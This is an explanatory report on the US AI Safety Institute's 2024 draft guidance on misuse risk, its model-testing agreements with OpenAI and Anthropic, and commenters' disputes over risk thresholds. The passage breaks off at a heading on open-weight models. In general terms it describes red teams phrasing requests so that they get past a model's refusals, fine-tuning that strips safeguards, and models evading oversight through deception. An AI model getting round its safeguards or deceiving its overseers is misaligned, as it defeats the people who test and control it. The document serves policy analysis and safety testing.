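# The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 misuse-risk guidance and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

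## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and what could it require?

The US AI Safety Institute was a US government office that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance for the companies that build them. The Biden administration set it up after an October 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance on how developers should keep people from deliberately using their models to do harm. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. No company was legally required to follow the guidance or sign an agreement. The office still exists, now under its third name, and still relies on voluntary agreements.

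NIST is a measurement and standards agency that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff produce test methods, reference data and technical specifications, which companies adopt largely because it helps if everyone measures the same way. Some of its standards bind federal agencies, but it does not license products or police private firms. In its release announcing the two agreements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST presented the institute as a continuation of more than 120 years of this work. The approach had supporters in both parties. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, praised NIST at his confirmation hearing in early 2025 and wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one the agency had used in cybersecurity (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of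 standards agency*).

### The order and its 270-day task

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and within days his administration announced the institute at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Britain set up the UK AI Safety Institute at about the same time.

Section 4.1 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), assigns the work to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and does not mention an AI safety institute. In section 4.1(a)(ii), the basis for the misuse guidance, Biden gave the department 270 days to write guidelines that would enable developers to carry out "red-teaming" tests. The order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, most often by a dedicated team that acts as an adversary. Subparagraph (A) calls for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness"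 of dual-use foundation models.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1, quotes that passage as the institute's authority and also cites a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST released the draft on 26 July 2024, exactly 270 days after the order. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists it as one of five products released that day. It was the only one still in draft. Three of the others were finished guidance documents that the public had commented on in the spring, and the fourth was a software package for testing how well AI systems stand up to attack.

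### Which models and which risk

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then put to many uses. The order's definition of a *dual-use* foundation model adds a condition about danger. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden's order gives three examples of such tasks:

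- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A general-purpose chatbot that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would therefore count. It would count even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, because the order expressly includes models provided to users with safeguards. This is sensible, since users sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, and anyone who has a copy of the model can often remove them with further training.

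Misuse risk is the risk that someone *deliberately* uses a model to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write code to break into a hospital's computers. If the same model gives a nurse the wrong dose by mistake, the result may be just as bad, but it isn't misuse. For this reason, the institute left bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) out of the draft and pointed readers to other NIST documents. The order's third example doesn't fit the category neatly, since a model can deceive its own operators without a malicious user. In the draft, the institute writes of models that "aid deception and obfuscation", which seems to refer more to people who deceive with a model's help.

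The institute also held that misuse risk depends not only on the model but on what malicious people want, what money and skills they have, and what defences society already has against them. A model that can describe a pathogen in detail adds less risk if nobody can buy the necessary materials. This makes misuse risk harder to measure than most of what NIST measures, because testing the model captures only part of it.

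### Guidance without force

The institute could not fine anyone, block or delay a release, or compel a developer to hand over a model. Section 4.1 calls for guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", and NIST described the misuse draft as "voluntary best practices". A regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the American market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective, whereas an AI developer that disliked the institute's findings could still release its model immediately.

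Lawyers call this kind of instrument *soft law*, meaning guidance, pledges and agreements that influence behavior but that no court will enforce. The institute's early dealings with industry are an example. In early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help it develop guidelines and standards. Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, Meyer notes, and the institute could not make them do so.

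The order did contain compulsory requirements, in section 4.2, but the institute was not in charge of them. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to instruct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies. Any company developing or intending to develop a potential dual-use foundation model had to tell the federal government its training plans, who held the model's weights (the file of trained parameters), how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other limits, this applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full capacity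 would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii), the same provision that produced the misuse draft. If the arrangement had lasted, NIST's voluntary guidance could have shaped the content of a compulsory report. In the meantime, companies had to describe any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. These were duties to disclose, and section 4.2 gave nobody the power to hold back a model whose results were alarming.

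The federal government has kept its approach voluntary since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI does not go as far as requiring formal licensing or preclearance.

### What already existed by July 2024

The institute's misuse draft uses the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. To *map* is to work out what could go wrong in a given setting and for whom. To *measure* is to test or otherwise assess how serious those risks are. To *manage* is to decide which risks to act on and then act. To *govern* is to settle who inside the organisation is responsible for this work and under what rules. For a developer worried about cyberattacks, that might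 mean listing the likely attackers, testing how well the model writes exploits, restricting access if it writes them too well, and naming the executive responsible for that decision. On the day the misuse draft came out, NIST also finalised a generative AI companion to the framework, which lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions.

The White House had also obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The companies made them on 21 July 2023, the date that *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks* (Groll and Vasquez, 2023) gives for Biden's meeting with AI executives. The commitments included internal and external security testing before release, protection of model weights and public reports on what the models could and could not do. They carried no penalty of their own for a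 company that broke them. NIST later said that its evaluations under the August 2024 agreements would build on these commitments and the executive order.

The promised testing is called *pre-deployment evaluation*, which means examining a model before the public can use it. Testers might, for instance, give an unreleased model a set of programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. The timing matters because the developer can still add safeguards or postpone the launch at that stage, but cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

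Three developers had gone further and published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that set out the precautions a company will take once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter security and safeguards at higher levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, scored models from low to critical on four kinds of risk and barred the release of any model that still scored high or above after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions, and committed the company to testing often enough to notice when a model was approaching one.

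Developers also regularly published test results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. The one OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 compared dangerous answers that testers got from an early version with the refusals of the launched version.

The largest developers had already included much of what the institute would recommend in their own policies, with thresholds they chose and tests they designed. This makes the guidance's influence hard to isolate. A company that later ran a test recommended in the draft may have been following the institute, keeping an earlier promise, or doing what it would have done anyway.

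### Three names since 2023

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In a follow-up order, he told his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to immediately review everything agencies had done under the old one. The revocation removed the old order's instructions to write guidelines and collect reports from companies. It did not abolish the institute, and the statute cited in the institute's draft remained in force because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by order.

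Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February 2025. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation, typically the first year of a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was barely a year old, and Meyer wrote that the plan might end the institute. That same month, the British government renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work.

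On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* points out that the new name drops the word "safety". Lutnick explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had been optional from the start, however, so companies were already free not to follow them.

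CAISI's tasks changed less than the statement's rhetoric suggested. It would stay within NIST, write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for national security risks, all of which the institute had done. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples did not include sexual imagery of children or non-consenting adults, which the 2024 draft had covered. He added the assessment of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, and of the state of international competition. CAISI was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across federal policy, from AI safety towards AI security.

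The office's second change of name came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department announced in *Super Intelligence* that it was updating its communications to match. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the order did not change the technology's legal definition, though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. By 12 October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

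The center's new name did not bring a new mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the June 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the agreements with developers are still voluntary. CAISSI remains a unit of the Commerce Department, although PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 CAISSI officials were informally answering to a White House office.

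## What does the July 2024 draft guidance ask developers to do?

In the July 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to decide before training a model how much misuse risk they would accept, to test the model against that limit, and to release it only if it stayed within the limit. It also advised them to watch for misuse after release and publish an account of what they had done. The institute did not say what the limit should be, and it left each developer to judge whether its own model had met it. NIST took comments until 9 September 2024 and heard from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied a longer second draft in January 2025.

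The draft mainly addresses a model's *initial developer*, the company that trains it, because that company has the most control over what the model can do, its safeguards and who can use it. A cloud company that runs the model for customers may share this responsibility. The draft excludes bias, hallucination and accidents. It also excludes smaller specialised models, which is a little odd, because some of them generate images and the draft covers sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the focus on malicious users in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but wrote that accidents and misaligned models would need guidance too.

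The draft has seven *objectives*, such as preventing theft of the model. Each objective has two to five *practices*, for a total of 21, and each practice has *recommendations* on how to carry it out. Of the 83 recommendations, 18 begin with the word "Consider". For every practice except publishing transparency reports, the institute also suggests *documentation*, which is records that a developer could show to the public or to selected parties as evidence of what it did. A developer may use other methods if it documents them to a similar level and explains why they work at least as well. This freedom would make it hard to show that a company had failed to follow the guidance, but the records would let outsiders see what it had done.

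### Why misuse risk is hard to measure

Before turning to the objectives, the institute lists seven difficulties:

- People can use a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, so nobody can anticipate every misuse.
- A model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of its performance on another, even when the two look alike.
- More data and computing power usually improve a model, but developers cannot predict precisely how they will affect a particular danger.
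- A dangerous capability does not translate directly into harm, and an attacker may already have better tools than the model.
- Methods for checking whether safeguards work under real conditions are immature.
- Experts on some dangers are scarce, and governments guard much of the knowledge about chemical and biological weapons.
- Testers struggle to imitate attackers, who may have more time or rarer skills, and the most realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

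Two biology studies from February 2026 show how much the results of a cheap test can differ from those of a realistic one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

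Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, and the models date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than today's. Still, the laboratory trial alone might have reassured a developer that would have had good reason to be alarmed if it had run only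 the computer-based test.

These difficulties affect how literally a company can take the rest of the draft. SIIA, a software trade association, asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer.

### Threat profiles and forecasts

Objective 1 is to anticipate misuse before the model exists. The developer starts by writing *threat profiles*, each describing a type of attacker, a capability of concern the attacker might use, and the malicious task the model might help with. The institute suggests asking outside experts to look for gaps in the profiles, possibly by letting them experiment freely with a model.

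An imaginary company, Larkfield, is planning a new general-purpose model. One of its threat profiles describes a man with no training in hacking who wants to break into a local clinic's network and demand a ransom. The capability of concern is the model's ability to coach a beginner through an attack. In a cybersecurity appendix to its second draft, the institute calls this kind of danger "accessibility" because the model enables more people to carry out an attack. Larkfield would need a separate profile for a skilled criminal gang, which would use the model to save time rather than to learn the basics.

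For each profile, the developer then estimates how much harm a successful attack would cause and how many people might try. It also estimates the *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds, by comparing the model's help with what the attacker can already get from other software and models. If the extortionist could buy a ready-made tool that does the whole job, a model that explains the job adds little risk. The developer should also ask whether defences elsewhere would prevent the harm however helpful the model was. For instance, good backups at the clinic would take away much of the extortionist's leverage.

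In the last part of the objective, the developer forecasts, before training, how capable the new model will be. The developer compares the planned model's characteristics with those of similar models that have already been tested, and states how uncertain the estimate is. If the forecast does not rule out a serious risk, the developer should consider measuring the model's capabilities periodically during training instead of relying on the forecast.

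Larkfield has built an isolated practice network that contains no real organisation's data. It gives groups of novices a week to break in. With a search engine and existing tools, 5% succeed, and with Larkfield's current model 7% do. The company expects the new model to raise this to between 10% and 30%. Because the range is so wide, it decides to test the model at several points during training. It files the threat profile, the impact assessment and the forecast, and will later add the measured result to show how accurate its forecasts are.

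### A threshold of the developer's choosing

Under Objective 2, the developer sets a *risk threshold* for each threat profile, the level of misuse risk it will not accept. It should consider whether the model makes the malicious task cheaper, lets more people do it, or lets each attacker do more damage. It should also weigh the model's benefits and any legal obligations. The objective's second practice is to write a roadmap with goals and dates for security and safeguards, and to plan what will change if the risk becomes unacceptable before those protections are ready.

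Larkfield decides not to release any model that lets more than 15% of novices break into its practice network, ten percentage points above the rate without AI. Its roadmap requires secure storage for the weights before training and a working misuse detector before launch. If either is late, the company will delay or restrict the launch. For this objective, Larkfield documents the threshold and the roadmap.

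Another developer could look at the same evidence, choose 30%, and still follow the guidance. The institute offers no number, method for choosing one, or example of a reasonable threshold. It probably could not have done much better in 2024, given how little anyone could measure. But it also recommends that developers refine their thresholds continuously, and lists an increase in expected benefits as one reason to do so. A company that found its model over the limit could therefore raise the limit because the model had turned out to be more useful than expected. The suggested documentation for this practice includes only the thresholds themselves, not the reasoning behind them or a history of changes, which might be the most informative part for outsiders.

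### Theft, and when to halt development

Safeguards protect a model only while its developer controls it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer monitoring their use or suspending their account. Objective 3 therefore concerns *model theft*, which the institute defines to include stealing the code or other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model.

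The developer first assesses who might steal the model, including its own employees, and how capable they are. It should consider hiring testers to attempt a break-in. Before developing a more capable model, it combines the model's expected capabilities with the estimated probability of theft and compares the result with its risk threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until it has reduced the risk of theft. This is one of the strongest recommendations in the draft because it applies to developing the model, not just releasing it. However, the institute doesn't provide a formula for combining the two estimates, and the developer makes both itself.

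The third practice is to maintain enough security to prevent model theft, with stronger protection for more dangerous models. Some measures are ordinary, such as following existing government cybersecurity guidance, and others are tailored to AI models. Because weights are very large files, a company can watch for unusually large transfers out of its network. It should also guard against *extraction attacks*, in which someone reconstructs part of a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers.

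The man in Larkfield's threat profile could not steal the weights himself, but he might download them after a more skilled thief had put them online. Larkfield hires penetration testers, who start from an ordinary employee's account and reach the server that will hold the weights. The company postpones training, cuts the number of employees with access and has the testers try again, and they fail. It keeps the theft assessment, the test results and a summary of its new security measures.

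### Measuring what the model can do

The two practices under Objective 4 are the most technical part of the draft. Practice 4.1 covers the model's capabilities, and Practice 4.2 covers whether an attacker could get past the safeguards to use those capabilities.

A realistic test of a dangerous capability may take months, so the institute allows developers to begin with simpler tests, such as automated exercises that are easier than the real malicious task. If the model fails these exercises, it very likely cannot do the harder task, and the developer may be able to stop there. If it passes, or the result is unclear, this does not show that the model is dangerous, but the developer cannot rule out the danger and must move on to a more demanding and precise test. By this logic, the large improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured at the computer would be a reason to run a laboratory trial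 like the one by Hong and colleagues, but would not show that novices could now make viruses.

Many of these tests use a *proxy task*, a safe task similar enough to the dangerous one to support a conclusion about it. Larkfield's practice network is a proxy for the clinic. Failure at the proxy task suggests failure at the real one only if the proxy is no harder. If Larkfield had defended its network much better than a typical clinic does, the novices' failure would prove very little. The institute made this condition explicit in its second draft, telling developers to ensure that red teams' proxy tasks are at least as easy as causing the real harm.

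A model's failure on a test is also poor evidence that it can't do the task if the testers gave it clumsy instructions or didn't give it suitable software tools. The institute asks developers to assess what an attacker could achieve with the model's weights and the ability to connect it to other tools. If an attacker could put more effort into improving the model's performance than the testers did, the developer should say so and allow for the resulting uncertainty. Developers should also try to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is.

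The allowance for effort matters because a trial with ordinary volunteers may underestimate how much a model could help a beginner who has learned how to question it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the available help.

Another shortcut, useful for minor updates, is to compare the new model with an older one whose risks the developer already knows. If the two perform similarly across a broad range of tests, the developer may be able to reuse the older model's risk results. If they don't, or if the comparison suggests a significant new risk, the developer should test the new model's dangerous capabilities separately. Two models with similar general scores may still differ on one dangerous task, and the institute itself raised this problem with inferring performance on one task from another.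 The developer should therefore record which tests it used to establish the similarity and how else the models might differ.

Larkfield begins with automated security exercises, and the new model solves most of them. Because that result does not rule out the danger, the company repeats its week-long trial with the safeguards switched off, and 25% of the novices break in, which is above the 15% threshold. Larkfield records the tasks, describes the method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and explains how the practice network relates to a real attack.

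### Testing the safeguards

Larkfield might still be able to release the model if its safeguards work, but Practice 4.2 puts the burden of proof on the developer. To claim that an attacker probably could not misuse the model, the developer should show that a well-resourced red team tried to misuse it, or tried a related proxy task, under realistic conditions and failed.

As with the capability tests, a failed attempt counts as evidence only if the attempt was good enough. Most of the nine recommendations for this practice are meant to ensure this. The developer should set a clear goal in advance, choose people who can achieve it and reward them for succeeding. The institute recommends outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the company and have no reason to want the test to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should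 consider protecting them from legal action.

The developer then compares the red team's skills, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. Where the attacker has an advantage, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access, making the task easier or splitting it into parts. For example, a few specialists testing for two weeks can make far fewer attempts than thousands of users can over months, but explaining the safeguards to the specialists can make up some of the difference. The developer should also consider each level of access an attacker might have, from sending questions over the internet to having the model's weights, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

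Red-team results can also go out of date. The institute asks developers to state how long they expect a result to hold, because once somebody publishes a way around a safeguard, any attacker can use it.

Larkfield's outside team finds a way to phrase requests that gets past the model's refusals. When the company gives this method to a new group of novices, 22% of them break in with the safeguards on, barely fewer than with them off. Checking only whether the model refused direct requests would have missed this. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Larkfield records the team's goal, expertise, time and methods, along with its results at each level of access.

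### Deciding whether to release

Objective 5 applies whenever a developer gives more people access to a model or gives existing users more control over it. For each proposed release, the developer assesses what an attacker could do with that kind of access. The draft distinguishes three main kinds. Users may send requests to a model on the developer's servers, through a website or an *API* (a connection that lets other software use the model). They may also be able to *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own data), which may weaken its refusals. Or they may download the weights, after which the developer has few ways to monitor their use of the model.

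The second practice is to put safeguards in place that are proportionate to the risk. In an appendix, the institute groups the options as follows:

- **Training:** filter dangerous material out of the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or make its safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning.
- **Detection and blocking:** use automated classifiers, with human reviewers where appropriate, to spot attempted misuse, then block the answers or restrict the users responsible.
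- **Limits on access:** start with a small audience, keep risky features for lower-risk users, or withdraw the model if serious misuse appears. For the most dangerous models, the developer can restrict and log its own employees' use.
- **Control of the weights:** decide whether to publish them, whether to allow fine-tuning and which employees can reach them.
- **Stopping development:** change the plan substantially, or do not build the model, if the other available safeguards are not enough.

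Much of this list is still current. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring and access control, all of which have counterparts in the institute's list. The survey also includes pre-deployment evaluation, which the institute treats as a separate objective. The institute warned that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that some harm privacy, research or transparency. It asked developers to obtain reliable evidence that a safeguard works before depending on it.

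The third practice is to release the model only if the developer has adequately managed the risk, and otherwise to modify, delay or cancel the release. The institute recommends considering a *margin of safety*, a gap between the estimated risk and the threshold. Attackers will keep finding new ways to use the model and avoid its safeguards, so a model just below the threshold at release may exceed it later. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. The draft contains no figure for either the margin or the threshold.

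Larkfield adds a misuse detector and brings back the red team. This time 8 of 100 novices break in. That is below the 15% limit, but with only 100 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, which leaves no margin for what attackers will learn later. Larkfield therefore launches the model to a small group of business customers and plans a wider release after a larger trial. It does not allow fine-tuning or publish the weights, because people who removed the safeguards would again break in at a rate near 25%. It records the access it has granted, the safeguards, the red-team results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

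If Larkfield had chosen 30% as its threshold, it could have released the first version without the detector.

### After release

Objective 6 has five practices, more than any other. The first is to monitor the places where people use the model, while protecting their privacy. Automated filters can check all the traffic and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers. The developer should keep testing these filters, because a lack of alerts may only mean that attackers have learned to evade the filters. It should also ask other companies that distribute the model to monitor their own channels and share what they find. If the weights are public, the developer cannot see what people do with the model, so the institute suggests looking for wider patterns of malicious activity but does not explain how.

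The second practice is to set up a process for responding to misuse. The developer decides in advance who is responsible and how they will respond to plausible emergencies, and may hold drills. Normally the developer can restrict access or strengthen the safeguards. If it has published the model's weights, it may only be able to apply what it learns to its next model.

The other three practices encourage people to report problems. A developer should protect and reward employees who raise concerns, and deal with those concerns promptly. It should publish a *safe harbor* policy, a promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It can also give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Finally, it should pay bounties for vulnerabilities, as many software companies do for security bugs.

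A month after the wider launch, an outside researcher sends Larkfield a new way to evade the detector and receives a bounty. The company searches its records and finds a user who used the same method to get help breaking into a clinic. It suspends the account, improves the detector and repeats the red-team exercise, since the earlier 8% result no longer holds. For this objective, the documents summarize the monitoring methods, the incident process, the policy on employees' reports, the safe harbor and the terms of the bounty. Most of them describe standing arrangements, so a company could complete them all without revealing how often it had caught misuse.

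### Disclosure without an outside judge

Developers should make some of that information public under Objective 7, on transparency, by publishing regular reports, for instance with each major version of a model. The reports cover the methods and results of pre-deployment tests, the model's safeguards, training data relevant to misuse, and how the developer makes release decisions. They also include advice for businesses that build on the model on how to manage the risk in their own products. The institute accepts that a developer must leave out details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless. Larkfield can therefore omit the requests that worked when it reports that its red team got past the first version's refusals.

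Developers should also report misuse to AI incident databases, which collect cases of harm involving AI so that others can learn from them. Each developer defines which kinds of events it will report, taking existing best practice into account. Larkfield decides to report confirmed attempts to attack healthcare organisations and submits the clinic case. The corresponding document describes its reporting process and gives an example of a reportable incident and the body that would receive the report.

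The remaining practice is the closest the institute comes to external oversight. The developer should regularly share information about how it has met all seven objectives, in at least as much detail as the draft's lists of documentation. The recipients should be independent of the teams that build and release the model and have the power to hold the company to account, for example by making its failings public. The developer should also document who receives the information and what kind they get.

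The institute does not say who these recipients should be, whether itself, another agency or a professional auditor. It also does not suggest that a release needs anyone's approval. If Larkfield sent its complete file to a university laboratory that considers the 15% threshold far too high, the laboratory could say so publicly, but Larkfield would still decide whether to keep the model on the market.

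## What did commenters dispute, and what did the second draft change?

The research groups and trade associations that published comments on the July 2024 draft mostly welcomed it, but several doubted that developers could carry it out. Commenters also disagreed about how it should treat models whose weights anyone can download. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order that led to the first. The new draft has 20 practices, down from 21, and 94 recommendations, up from 83. Three new appendices account for most of its extra length. It also gives developers a little more latitude, since 26 recommendations begin with "Consider", up from 18.

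NIST lists the main changes in its notice about the second draft but does not say who asked for them. There were more than 70 commenters, so a change that fits one group's request may be due as much to another's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not seem to have published their own comments, though they may have sent some privately. Meta may also have influenced the draft indirectly through the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development that it launched with IBM in 2023. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

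### Measurements nobody could yet make

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) largely agreed with the objectives but was not confident that developers could meet them. It wrote that measurements of a model's abilities and risks may be too uncertain to guide decisions, possibly for the foreseeable future. The AI Safety Institute's first draft had warned that a cheap test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. MIRI replied that a test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, since a model that fails to exploit one class of software flaw may succeed with another, especially if an attacker gives it the right documentation. MIRI thought this much uncertainty could be a reason not to release a powerful model widely.

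The software trade association SIIA also stressed the uncertainty, but it wanted the institute to ask for less. Its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's voluntary guidance into law, for example in Colorado's AI act. A practice that nobody knew how to carry out could therefore become a legal duty, which helps explain why SIIA wanted such practices labelled "aspirational".

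The institute partly accommodated both groups. In a footnote to the second draft, it conceded that current science may not allow developers to achieve some objectives fully, and that the practices may then only bring them closer. It also told developers to allow for how immature their measurement methods are. However, it did not label individual practices as SIIA had asked, and it even removed "aspirational" from its definition of an objective, which is now a "target outcome".

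The new appendices supply some of the technical guidance that SIIA found missing. Appendix C sorts tests by their setting (from written questions to laboratory work), by how testers grade them, and by how closely the task resembles real misuse. It also distinguishes tests of a model working alone from *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps its users. Appendices D and E apply the guidance to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

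Appendix D has the most detailed advice on uplift studies. The institute recommends recruiting enough people to rule out a worrying effect, giving them time to learn how to question the model, and letting them attempt each laboratory task more than once. It also suggests looking closely at the most successful participants, because their results may reveal a serious risk even when the average improvement is small. Recruiting enough people is difficult, and even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

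The same appendix describes a problem with the institute's advice to begin with cheap tests. The institute observes that leading models often match human experts on biology tasks that are simpler than real misuse. Easy tests can rule out little for those models, so the developer has to pay for the harder ones.

### Risk thresholds and halting development

Some commenters thought the first draft's central decision rule, comparing a model's estimated risk with a threshold, was unworkable. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers associated with GovAI, argued in their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* that estimates of the probability and severity of harm were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They preferred *capability thresholds*, where a developer specifies a dangerous ability in advance and releases a model that has it only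 with adequate safeguards. Risk thresholds would still help the developer choose where to set the capability thresholds.

The 15% limit that the imaginary company Larkfield set on successful novices was arguably already a capability threshold. Larkfield could measure that figure in a trial, but it could only guess how many real clinics would be attacked.

MIRI wanted to keep risk thresholds and make them stricter. One of its examples was a promise not to deploy a model if deployment had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. It wanted outside experts to at least review such limits, and ideally to set or approve them. MIRI admitted that no good methods existed for telling whether a model had crossed such a limit. For the gravest risks, it therefore wanted an independently assessed *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough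 to use in a particular setting. Schuett and colleagues also recommended safety cases for the most capable models.

In the second draft, the institute dropped the practice of setting a risk threshold for each threat profile. Developers should instead match each dangerous capability they expect to the safeguards it would require. Schuett and colleagues proposed a similar approach, but with a firm rule against releasing a model until those safeguards are in place. The second draft improves on the first in one respect, because developers should now document their criteria and explain why their safeguards are adequate, while the first draft called only for a record of the thresholds. But no outsider has to agree with the explanation, and the practices do not include a safety case.

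The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the first draft's risk thresholds in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) requested changes on five subjects, starting with the risk thresholds.

Commenters also wanted firmer advice on when to stop. Titus and Langevin (2024), writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*, asked the institute to use the phrase "adjust or halt further development" consistently. They noted that leading companies had gone further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 by promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. MIRI asked for "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model reached certain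 capabilities.

The institute mostly moved in the other direction:

| Situation | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot manage the risk of a release | Decide whether to modify, delay or cancel it | Decide whether to modify or delay it |
| The available safeguards are not sufficient | Change the plan substantially, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan substantially, if necessary by delaying development |
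| Somebody might steal the model | Estimate the risk before development, and adjust or halt until it is within the thresholds | Develop only if the risk is sufficiently low, and adjust or halt on learning that it has increased |

The heading above the advice on insufficient safeguards still contains an instruction for developers to stop, so the draft is not entirely consistent. But a company could now follow most of NIST's advice on stopping and still break its Seoul promise.

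### Models with open weights

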